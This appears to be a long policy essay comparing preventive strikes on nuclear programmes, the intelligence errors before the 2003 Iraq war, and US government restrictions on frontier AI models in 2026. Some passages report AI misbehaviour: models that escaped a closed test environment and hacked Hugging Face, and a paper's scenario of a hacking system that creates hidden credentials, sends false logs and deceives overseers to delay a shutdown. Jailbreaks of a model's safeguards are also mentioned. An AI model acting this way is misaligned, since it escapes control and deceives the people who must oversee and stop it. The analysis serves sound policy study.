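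The new war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). An interim agreement in June 2026 required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). A few days later, Vice-President J.D. Vance said Iran had agreed to let inspectors return, The Straits Times reported in *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026).

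Five months later, inspectors still had not entered the sites bombed in 2025, and had inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant since the June 2025 war. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but the agency had not verified Iran's stock for 17 months. AP reported that Iran refused to discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening further attacks, and that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

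The strikes reduced what outsiders know about Iran's nuclear programme, and the clearest example is the enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about this new plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, so its capacity to enrich is probably much smaller than before. But the next government that has to estimate how close Iran is to a bomb will have far less information than Israel and the United States had in June 2025.

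### When governments attack

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, many of them during ongoing wars. Drawing on statistical research with Sarah Kreps, he finds that governments are more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, when they have fought the other country before and when it is authoritarian. All the targets in his survey were non-democratic, although several democracies also sought nuclear weapons. Israel had poor relations with Algeria and some reason to suspect its nuclear programme, but the two had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors.

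These factors help predict who will attack whom, but they change too slowly to explain when. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, 2016) addresses the timing with a model in which one state can work on a bomb while the other sees only imperfect signs of its progress. The observer keeps revising its estimate of that progress, and without an agreement it may attack once it believes the rival is close to success.

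A simplified version shows how much the decision to attack depends on the estimate. Let *p* be the chance that the rival gets the bomb before the observer's next opportunity to act, *L* the loss the observer expects if that happens, and *C* the loss it expects from attacking. The observer prefers to attack when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is ten times *C*, it attacks once *p* passes 10%. Two governments with identical interests would then act differently if one put *p* at 5% and the other at 20%, a smaller gap than the one between the CIA and Israel over Osirak. This version assumes that an attack removes the danger. If an attack only delays the bomb, or makes the rival more determined, *p* has to be higher to justify attacking.

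Governments have also decided against attacks, often because of the risks. In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered using force against China's nuclear programme, including Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons. In 1964 a State Department analyst, Robert Johnson, argued that a Chinese bomb would change too little to justify the risks of an attack. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked strike, and China carried out its first test in October. The United States came to accept a nuclear-armed China and opened relations with it within a decade. The case shows that a preventive war can look necessary and turn out not to be, though nobody in 1964 could have been sure that things would go so well.

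India planned to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s, and once called off the raid at the last minute. Fuhrmann cites Indian fears of international condemnation as one reason it held back. American officials considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, before the agreement that froze its plutonium production. North Korea later built a bomb anyway, so that case is less reassuring than China's, but a strike might have started a major war in Korea.

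### From reactors to data centres

A government that used force to stop a rival's AI project would struggle to justify it as self-defence. On every reading, that right depends on the possibility that somebody may carry out an armed attack. A nuclear weapon is made for such an attack, but many people who fear advanced AI expect its developers to lose control of it by accident. Tsagourias's factors would help a government that had evidence of a planned AI-enabled attack much more than one that feared only that a rival's laboratory was careless.

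Large AI data centres are as hard to hide as reactors, but it is harder to tell what they are being used for. Technicians at Osirak could have watched for fuel rods being moved, whereas an operator can switch a data centre from running models to training them without moving anything.

Iraq and Syria each had what Fuhrmann calls a chokepoint, a single facility whose loss would delay the whole programme. He listed six sites in Iran that an attacker would probably have to destroy, and thought an attack was much less likely to succeed there. Large AI developers use many data centres and can rent others, so in this respect they resemble Iran more than Iraq.

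AI programmes could also recover quickly from an attack. Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, whereas the fastest large data centres take four to 12 months to build, on Finke's figures. Finke assumes that the leading country is seven months ahead. If an attack destroyed the only site where that country could train its models, and its rival kept working at the same pace, the leader would still be three months ahead after a four-month rebuild but five months behind after a 12-month one. An attack might therefore change who wins the race without stopping it. The delay would be longer if the leader could not buy replacement chips, and shorter if it had spare capacity elsewhere.

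Destroying the building also would not destroy the results of past training, because a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a file that can be copied and kept elsewhere. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Iran may have saved its uranium by moving it, but it could not copy it. Destroying chips would still limit how widely a developer could run its model and how soon it could train a better one, so an attack would probably be more useful before a training run than after it.

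Civilian use can make an attack on a nuclear facility or a data centre more harmful. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station during their war in the 1980s. Israel said it struck Osirak before the reactor started operating, partly to avoid spreading radioactive material over Baghdad. A bombed data centre would release no radioactive material, but hospitals, banks and government offices might depend on it, including some in countries outside the dispute.

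The biggest difference is that the leading AI powers, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons. In the cases Fuhrmann describes, governments considered attacking nuclear sites in nuclear-armed states but almost never did so. Soviet leaders seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969 but held back. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 war but missed by a wide margin. MAIM, which relies on threats to disable AI projects, would have to deter nuclear-armed states. Covert sabotage would be less likely than bombing to start a war. Stuxnet did not start one, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

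## Iraq in 2003: a wrong judgment acted upon

In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, mainly to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Their intelligence agencies had misjudged what Iraq possessed. The two governments also went to war without a Security Council finding that Iraq had missed its last chance to disarm, although many lawyers thought they needed one. Either failure could have happened without the other. The Council might have approved the war on the same bad evidence, or the agencies might have been right about weapons that nobody had authority to remove by force.

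### Three resolutions

After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, Council resolution 678 authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres, and let inspectors verify that it had done so.

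The British case for war in 2003 rested on the "revival" argument. On this view, the ceasefire had suspended the authority to use force without ending it, so a serious enough breach would revive it without new authorisation. Britain had relied on this argument to justify air strikes in 1993 and 1998. Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, accepted it in secret advice to Prime Minister Tony Blair on 7 March 2003, which the Guardian later published as *Full text* (Goldsmith, 2005). He admitted that few academic lawyers agreed with it.

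Someone still had to determine that Iraq had committed such a breach. Britain had always held that only the Council could do so, because the Council had set the terms, and the UN's chief lawyer had taken the same view in 1992. The United States regarded a breach as an objective fact that any member state could assess. Goldsmith knew of no other government that agreed. The American position was a form of auto-interpretation, since it allowed one state's reading to restart a war.

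Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, did not resolve the disagreement. The Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" and gave it a final opportunity to comply. False declarations and any failure to cooperate fully would be a "further material breach", which would go to the Council "for assessment". The Council would then meet "to consider the situation". The resolution did not specify what would happen if the Council met and could not agree.

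The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) records how differently members read the resolution when they explained their votes that morning. The American ambassador said it contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" on the use of force. He added that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop any state from enforcing the UN's demands itself. Britain promised that the matter would return to the Council for discussion if there was a further breach. France expected the Council to decide on a course of action, and Mexico said that force would need the Council's prior, explicit authorisation. Russia warned against "unilateral interpretation".

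The negotiating history does not settle which side was right. France and Russia had proposed wording that required a further decision and failed to get it, which supports the American reading. But the United States had also dropped its opening demand for advance authorisation to use force. American officials told Goldsmith that France knew it was voting to require only a further discussion. He found them sincere, but had little hard evidence for their claim beyond "a couple of telegrams". The Council was probably unanimous because each side could keep its own reading of the text.

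### From a "reasonable case" to war

In mid-January 2003 Goldsmith told Blair that war would need another resolution. By the end of February, after hearing the American account in Washington, he thought a "reasonable case" could be made that war was lawful without one. In his advice of 7 March he still called a further resolution the safest course and warned that a court might well decide that the law required it. He also set out what seems the strongest objection to the American reading, which is that if the Council only had to hold a discussion, a war could go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of members opposed it.

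Britain, the United States and Spain tried to get a further Security Council resolution. Under their draft of 7 March, Iraq would have missed its final opportunity to comply unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it was cooperating fully. The decision would formally have stayed with the Council, but failure would have become the default. A finding of compliance would have needed nine votes and no veto, so the United States alone could have blocked it. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, records that the American secretary of state counted only seven solid votes for the draft. France and Russia had also said they would not let a resolution authorising force pass. The sponsors never put their draft to a vote.

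Britain's military chiefs and civil service wanted a clearer answer than "reasonable case". Goldsmith then advised that the "better view" was that war would be lawful, and on 14 March he asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches. Blair confirmed it the next day, although he had concluded at a Cabinet meeting on 6 March that it was for the Security Council to determine whether Iraq was cooperating fully.

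Whether a government "cooperates fully" is a question of degree, much like whether AI does "most" of a laboratory's research. This weakens one possible defence of the British position, that Blair was only confirming facts because the Council had decided in advance what would count as a breach. Sir John Chilcot, who chaired the inquiry, said the precise basis for Blair's decision was not clear. In *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016), he declined to say whether the war was lawful, because only a proper court could decide that. But he concluded that Britain had undermined the Security Council's authority while claiming to uphold it.

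### What the agencies believed and what Iraq had

In September 2002 American senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by all American intelligence agencies, on Iraq's weapons. The agencies had never produced one devoted to the subject, according to the Senate's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, and they wrote this one in about three weeks. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year searching the country and interviewing officials and scientists. The table compares its 2004 findings with the estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002).

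| | The estimate, October 2002 | The Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Production under way again, with probably 100 to 500 tons in stock | Iraq destroyed its stockpile in 1991. A few old munitions remained |
| Biological | All key parts of the programme active, including mobile factories | No programme after 1996 and no mobile factories |
| Nuclear | Programme restarted, with a weapon likely by 2007 to 2009 | Programme ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it |
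| Missiles | Some above the 150-kilometre limit, and perhaps a few dozen hidden Scuds | Some above the limit, but no hidden Scuds |

The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to resume some of this work once sanctions ended. Blair later relied on that finding, but Chilcot pointed out that it was not the explanation Blair had given before the war.

Iraq may have broken resolution 1441 even though it had no weapons stockpiles, since the resolution demanded an accurate declaration and full cooperation. The legal condition for war could therefore have been met without the danger it was meant to address. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it treated a refusal to admit inspectors as proof of forbidden training.

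### The tubes, the defector and the forged letters

The nuclear judgment depended heavily on aluminium tubes. From 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of them in a high-strength alloy, and most American agencies believed it wanted them as rotors for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, because of how many Iraq wanted, how it tested them and how little it did to hide the purchases. The dissenters were right. Iraq already made a rocket with tubes of the same alloy and size. But the Energy Department weakened its dissent by agreeing, on other evidence, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

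The evidence for the mobile factories came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. In 2000 and 2001, American military intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports based on what he told German officers. The Germans did not let the CIA question him. A CIA officer said that a German contact had warned him in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, but the agency's leaders denied receiving the warning. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the factories to the Security Council, citing an "eyewitness". Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

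A third claim was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger. It appeared in the body of the estimate but not among its main judgments, and the State Department's bureau called such claims "highly dubious". In October 2002 the CIA persuaded the White House to remove it from one speech, but in January President George W. Bush used a version of it, attributed to British intelligence. American agencies had held copies of letters about the supposed sale since October. When the IAEA received them in February, it quickly recognised them as forgeries. One carried the name of a minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. The British government maintained that it had other evidence of an Iraqi approach to Niger, and Lord Butler's review of British intelligence in 2004 considered that claim well founded.

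### What the inspectors reported

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before they left in March 2003. They found some empty chemical warheads and some missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Iraq began to destroy the missiles under their supervision. The inspectors found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programmes to make them.

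On 7 March Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Council that Iraq had become more helpful since late January, though not as promptly as the resolution demanded. He needed months to finish. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no indication that Iraq had resumed nuclear work since 1998, and said that the tubes were probably for rockets and the Niger letters were not authentic. Three days later Blix reminded the British ambassador that his team still had no clear evidence that Iraq possessed any weapons of mass destruction.

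By then, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Bush was unwilling to accept delay. American planners had considered starting the war as early as 12 March, and commanders feared that waiting would cost lives and give Iraq time to prepare. Goldsmith had told Blair that the inspectors' views would be "highly significant" in deciding whether Iraq had failed its final test. The two governments were asking the inspectors for an answer, but the military timetable left too little time to reach one.

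### How the error grew

The commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It found that analysts had started by assuming Iraq still had them, and had come to demand proof that it did not. The Iraq Inquiry described much the same "ingrained belief" in London. According to its *Executive Summary*, British assessments relied too heavily on Iraq's past behaviour as a guide to its present actions.

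With that assumption in place, a search that found nothing looked like proof of good hiding. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that a country has banned weapons, and a 50% chance that inspectors would find them if they existed. If the inspectors find nothing, the analyst's estimate should fall to 67%, and if a second, equally good search also finds nothing, it should fall to 50%. An analyst who expects perfect concealment stays at 80% however many searches fail. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, so some allowance for concealment was reasonable, but it was a mistake to allow so much that no result could count against the theory.

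Analysts also treated connected reports as independent. If a report is four times as likely if the weapons exist as if they do not, it should raise an even chance to 80%. Three independent reports like this would raise it to over 98%, but three reports that all go back to Curveball still justify only 80%. Satellite pictures misled analysts in a similar way. They saw more suspicious lorries at Iraqi depots in 2002 partly because the United States was photographing the depots more often.

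The published judgments then left out doubts that had appeared in the classified ones. The agencies wrote in the classified estimate, "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the opening of the CIA's public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), left out "We judge that". The agencies also admitted in the classified text that they had "little specific information" about the chemical stockpile, although they had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical weapons. In Britain, the Butler review found that the government's judgments went to "the outer limits of the intelligence available", according to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*.

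Leaders also gave less emphasis to the judgments that weighed against war. The agencies thought Saddam was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being, but would probably attempt them if he feared an attack that threatened his regime. On that view, an invasion would increase the danger it was meant to remove. The agencies had low confidence in this part of the estimate, but it concerned Saddam's intentions, which mattered at least as much as his weapons stocks.

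In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis was more sympathetic to the analysts than the official inquiries were. He argued that their conclusion was the most plausible one available. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and endured ruinous sanctions that he could apparently have ended by proving he had disarmed. Few people guessed that he wanted Iran to remain unsure, or that he had destroyed weapons in secret and kept too few records to prove it. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. This seems right about the autumn of 2002 but less convincing about March 2003, by which time inspectors had checked many of the suspected sites and undermined two of the main nuclear claims.

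Analysts were also reacting to earlier underestimates of Iraq's weapons programmes. Before the 1991 war, Western agencies had missed much of its nuclear programme, including an attempt to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method most experts considered obsolete. In 1995 a defection helped expose how large Iraq's biological programme had been. The Butler review suggested that overreaction to such failures had turned worst-case estimates into accepted wisdom. A government that simply became more sceptical after 2003 would risk missing a real programme, as Western agencies did in the 1980s.

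### Whether politics shaped the analysis

The Robb–Silberman commission and a 2004 Senate inquiry found no analyst who had changed a judgment because of political pressure. Jervis added that the agencies had held most of these beliefs before Bush took office, and that French and German intelligence also suspected hidden weapons even though their governments opposed the war. He noted that the White House had pushed harder for evidence linking Saddam to al-Qaeda and that the CIA had largely resisted.

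Paul Pillar, then the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East, replied that pressure rarely takes the form of an order. Everyone knew which answers the White House wanted, he said, and the White House used intelligence to defend a decision it had already made. The minutes of a British meeting in July 2002 record the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, saying after talks in Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Even the commission accepted that the climate had not encouraged doubt.

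Many people without a stake in the war also believed that Iraq had weapons, so politics probably did not create that belief. Politics may better explain why the agencies expressed it so confidently, and why nobody ordered a full reassessment when the inspectors found so little. Gordon and Trainor, historians of the war, point out that much of the 2002 estimate's evidence on chemical and biological weapons resembled that in a December 2000 assessment, but the estimate omitted the earlier assessment's caveats.

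### A government judging a rival's AI

A government watching a rival's AI programme would also have to interpret purchases with more than one use, such as large orders of advanced chips. The dispute over the tubes suggests that the government should ask engineers who build such systems what each use would require, and give their answer more weight than the majority view among agencies. Secrecy alone would not be proof either, because a laboratory has commercial reasons to hide its work and may also fear theft by a third country.

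Before it looks at the evidence, the government should decide what it would expect to see if its rival were complying. Otherwise it could read a quiet data centre as evidence that the training had moved elsewhere. It should also trace each report to its origin. One engineer who leaves a Chinese laboratory and talks to the agencies of three Western governments is still one source, even if those governments then cite each other.

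Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed, and the rival has an interest in avoiding that position. A developer that deletes a dangerous model in private cannot show that no copy remains. Inspectors who watched the deletion and kept the training records could not rule out a copy either, but other states would have much less reason to suspect one.

AI could add to the errors. CNN reported in September 2026 that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, after an analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format hid how weak it was. CNN relied on four unnamed people, only one of whom said the episode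 "almost started a war". Aircraft were already in the air when officials went back to the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

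## The US government's decisions to hold back AI models in 2026

In 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models, asked OpenAI to limit a release, and reportedly asked both companies to pause a line of research. American companies had built the models and the government's own experts could test them, whereas a government judging a rival's weapons programme has to rely on purchases, defectors and satellite pictures. The US measures restricted release or research at home and did not enforce an international halt, but they are among the clearest cases so far of a government deciding for itself that an AI model was too dangerous to circulate.

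### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials in Washington. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", in consultation with other officials and based on classified tests of the models' cyberattack capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

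The scheme was formally voluntary. The order disclaims mandatory licensing and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require permission without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations thought defining a covered model would be the hardest part. Agencies had 60 days to define the term and design the framework, but the government restricted models from two companies within the first 24 days.

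### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

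Lutnick did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence, and only of one narrow "jailbreak" (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, wrote that the order reportedly came after a report from Amazon made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos.

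Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If that is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable could not have denied China this particular ability.

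Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that result, and the government may have had classified evidence, but the case for an emergency order looks weak on the public evidence. Officials could have reasoned that one small hole in Fable's safeguards made a larger one more likely, and that a larger one could expose Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of those abilities. But it had said so when it released Fable, after weeks of testing in which the government took part, and the same worry applies to other companies' models. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

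The legal basis was also uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this regulation concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order applied to all foreigners.

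The essay also argues that using a model probably does not count as an export, because a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights. The government's best reply is probably that a rival could train its own model on a large number of such answers, a technique called distillation. But under the same rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made similar arguments. The department lifted the controls a week later.

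S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. One department had therefore made the determination without formal review by anyone else. It also decided when the danger was over, allowing a set of American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

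Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on these and future models. He kept the right to reimpose controls "should circumstances change", and the law firm Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for doing so. The government seems to have lifted the restrictions more because of these commitments than because it had found that the models had become safe. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the new filter did little to reduce the danger, and the government mainly gained influence over Anthropic's next release.

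### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration's stated reason was to give intelligence agencies time to identify security threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. The administration approved customers case by case, and the criteria were unclear.

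OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and said in its announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. The administration cleared a general release on 7 July, and OpenAI launched the model two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

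On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, and an unreleased prototype had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Limits on customers could not have prevented this, because it began in the company's own testing. A government worried about what a model might do by itself would have to restrict it earlier, during development.

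### Licensing in practice

Many observers concluded that the government was now licensing AI models. Conner (2026) made this case in the legal publication Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, and at more length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote that no single step created a licensing system, but that the government was now setting the standards, choosing who got early access and deciding when companies could release models. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the political right.

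The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether companies could share models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Some of this secrecy can reasonably be defended. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to pass them, and hostile governments would learn which abilities the agency feared most. A public hearing before every restriction would also give attackers time to use the model. Tech Policy Press accepts that the tests may stay classified, but suggests a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether they are under review. Anthropic wants the government to be able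 to block unsafe releases, under a statute and through a transparent process.

Secrecy makes it hard to know whether the government is acting in good faith. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models and had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials may have been acting more to punish a company they disliked than to respond to a danger. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later suggests that this was not the whole explanation, although OpenAI received a polite request rather than an order on a Friday evening, as Anthropic had. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

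There may have been other cases. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the NSA's review to a secret regulatory regime. Other governments cannot rely on decisions they do not know about. If the United States agreed with China to stop at a certain level of cyber capability, a classified American threshold would not help China check whether American laboratories had reached it.

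### A request to stop research

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. Of the 2026 measures, this request came closest to a halt because it concerned research and not just the release of models.

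According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The NSA was therefore acting on a forecast, the kind of evidence that the two governments in the earlier example might refuse to accept from each other. This forecast was more credible because the companies making it stood to lose by doing so.

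In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies agreed to one. Neither the NSA nor the companies have cited a legal power behind the request.

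A foreign government might view the request with more suspicion, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and a small team working closely with it could give the United States private knowledge of how to read other countries' messages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". Those aims could justify keeping dangerous results secret, but they would not reassure a rival that American research had stopped.

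### Allies and China

The June order treated allies much like adversaries. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land, but eleven days later Anthropic would have needed a licence to provide it. Read literally, the order also shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported uncertainty among allies whose cyber capabilities suffered from losing access, and access to advanced models came up in talks at that month's G7 summit. If such an order lasted, allies would have good reason to build their own models or buy Chinese ones. It could also raise the same dispute over the security exception as China's trade complaint about chips.

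The restrictions did not apply to China's laboratories. RANE warned in late June that limits on American releases could let Chinese competitors win, both in developing models and in selling them abroad. This is a serious risk when a government restricts only its own companies, though a delay of two or three weeks probably changed little.

The nearest Chinese equivalent is a standing system of approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says the Chinese government can veto which AI products its citizens use and what those products say. China could use this power to keep a model off its home market, but controlling what people read is different from finding that a model is too dangerous to exist. The institute worries that Washington could move from security checks to political control, since a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions.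 For a halt, it matters more whether either government could stop a model that its developer was unable or unwilling to switch off.

### Deciding to stop a system and stopping it

Anthropic took Fable offline within hours because it controlled the model and chose to obey. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), considers what American officials could do without that cooperation. It concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly.

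In the main example, a medium-sized company licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented data centre. The adapted system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates login credentials that nobody has listed, so revoking the known ones does not stop it. It also sends its owner false logs. The original developer cannot switch the system off, because the licence gave the developer no control over adapted versions. The data centre's operator could shut down the building, but if it refuses, officials need a court order, which takes time. Cutting the internet connection requires reaching many private companies, and missing one could be enough for the attempt to fail. Cutting the grid connection may not work either, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost grid power.

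Officials might also lose time because people don't agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could cause this delay by deceiving the people in charge. They criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Making it clearer who decides would still help with this delay over agreement, but someone would also have to cut the system's power, including any supply from diesel generators.

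Their example assumes that the system runs on hardware somebody can locate and cannot quickly copy itself elsewhere. Developers lose control of a model once its weights are published, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so such models are harder to stop. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so there are more places to search, and they are smaller and less visible. These difficulties arise even inside the United States, where officials can at least go to a judge. If the system were running in China, they would have to persuade the Chinese government to act or find a way to disable the data centre themselves.

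## Mutual assured AI malfunction: deterrence by threat of sabotage

Governments that can disable each other's data centres might use that ability to stop dangerous AI projects before they finish. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called their approach mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and predicts that rivals will sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world by building it first.

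### From fear of a rival to sabotage

The argument starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence is dangerous whether or not the rival controls it. A government that controlled it could develop new weapons faster than other states could respond, and might learn how to neutralise their nuclear forces. If the government lost control, the system could threaten every country, including that government's allies. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the proposal, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja (2025) add that assurances would not remove the fear, since Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

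*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the most likely route to dominance is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and each generation designs the next. A country with a lead of a few months could then pull far ahead. People would also supervise little of the work, which would make a loss of control more likely.

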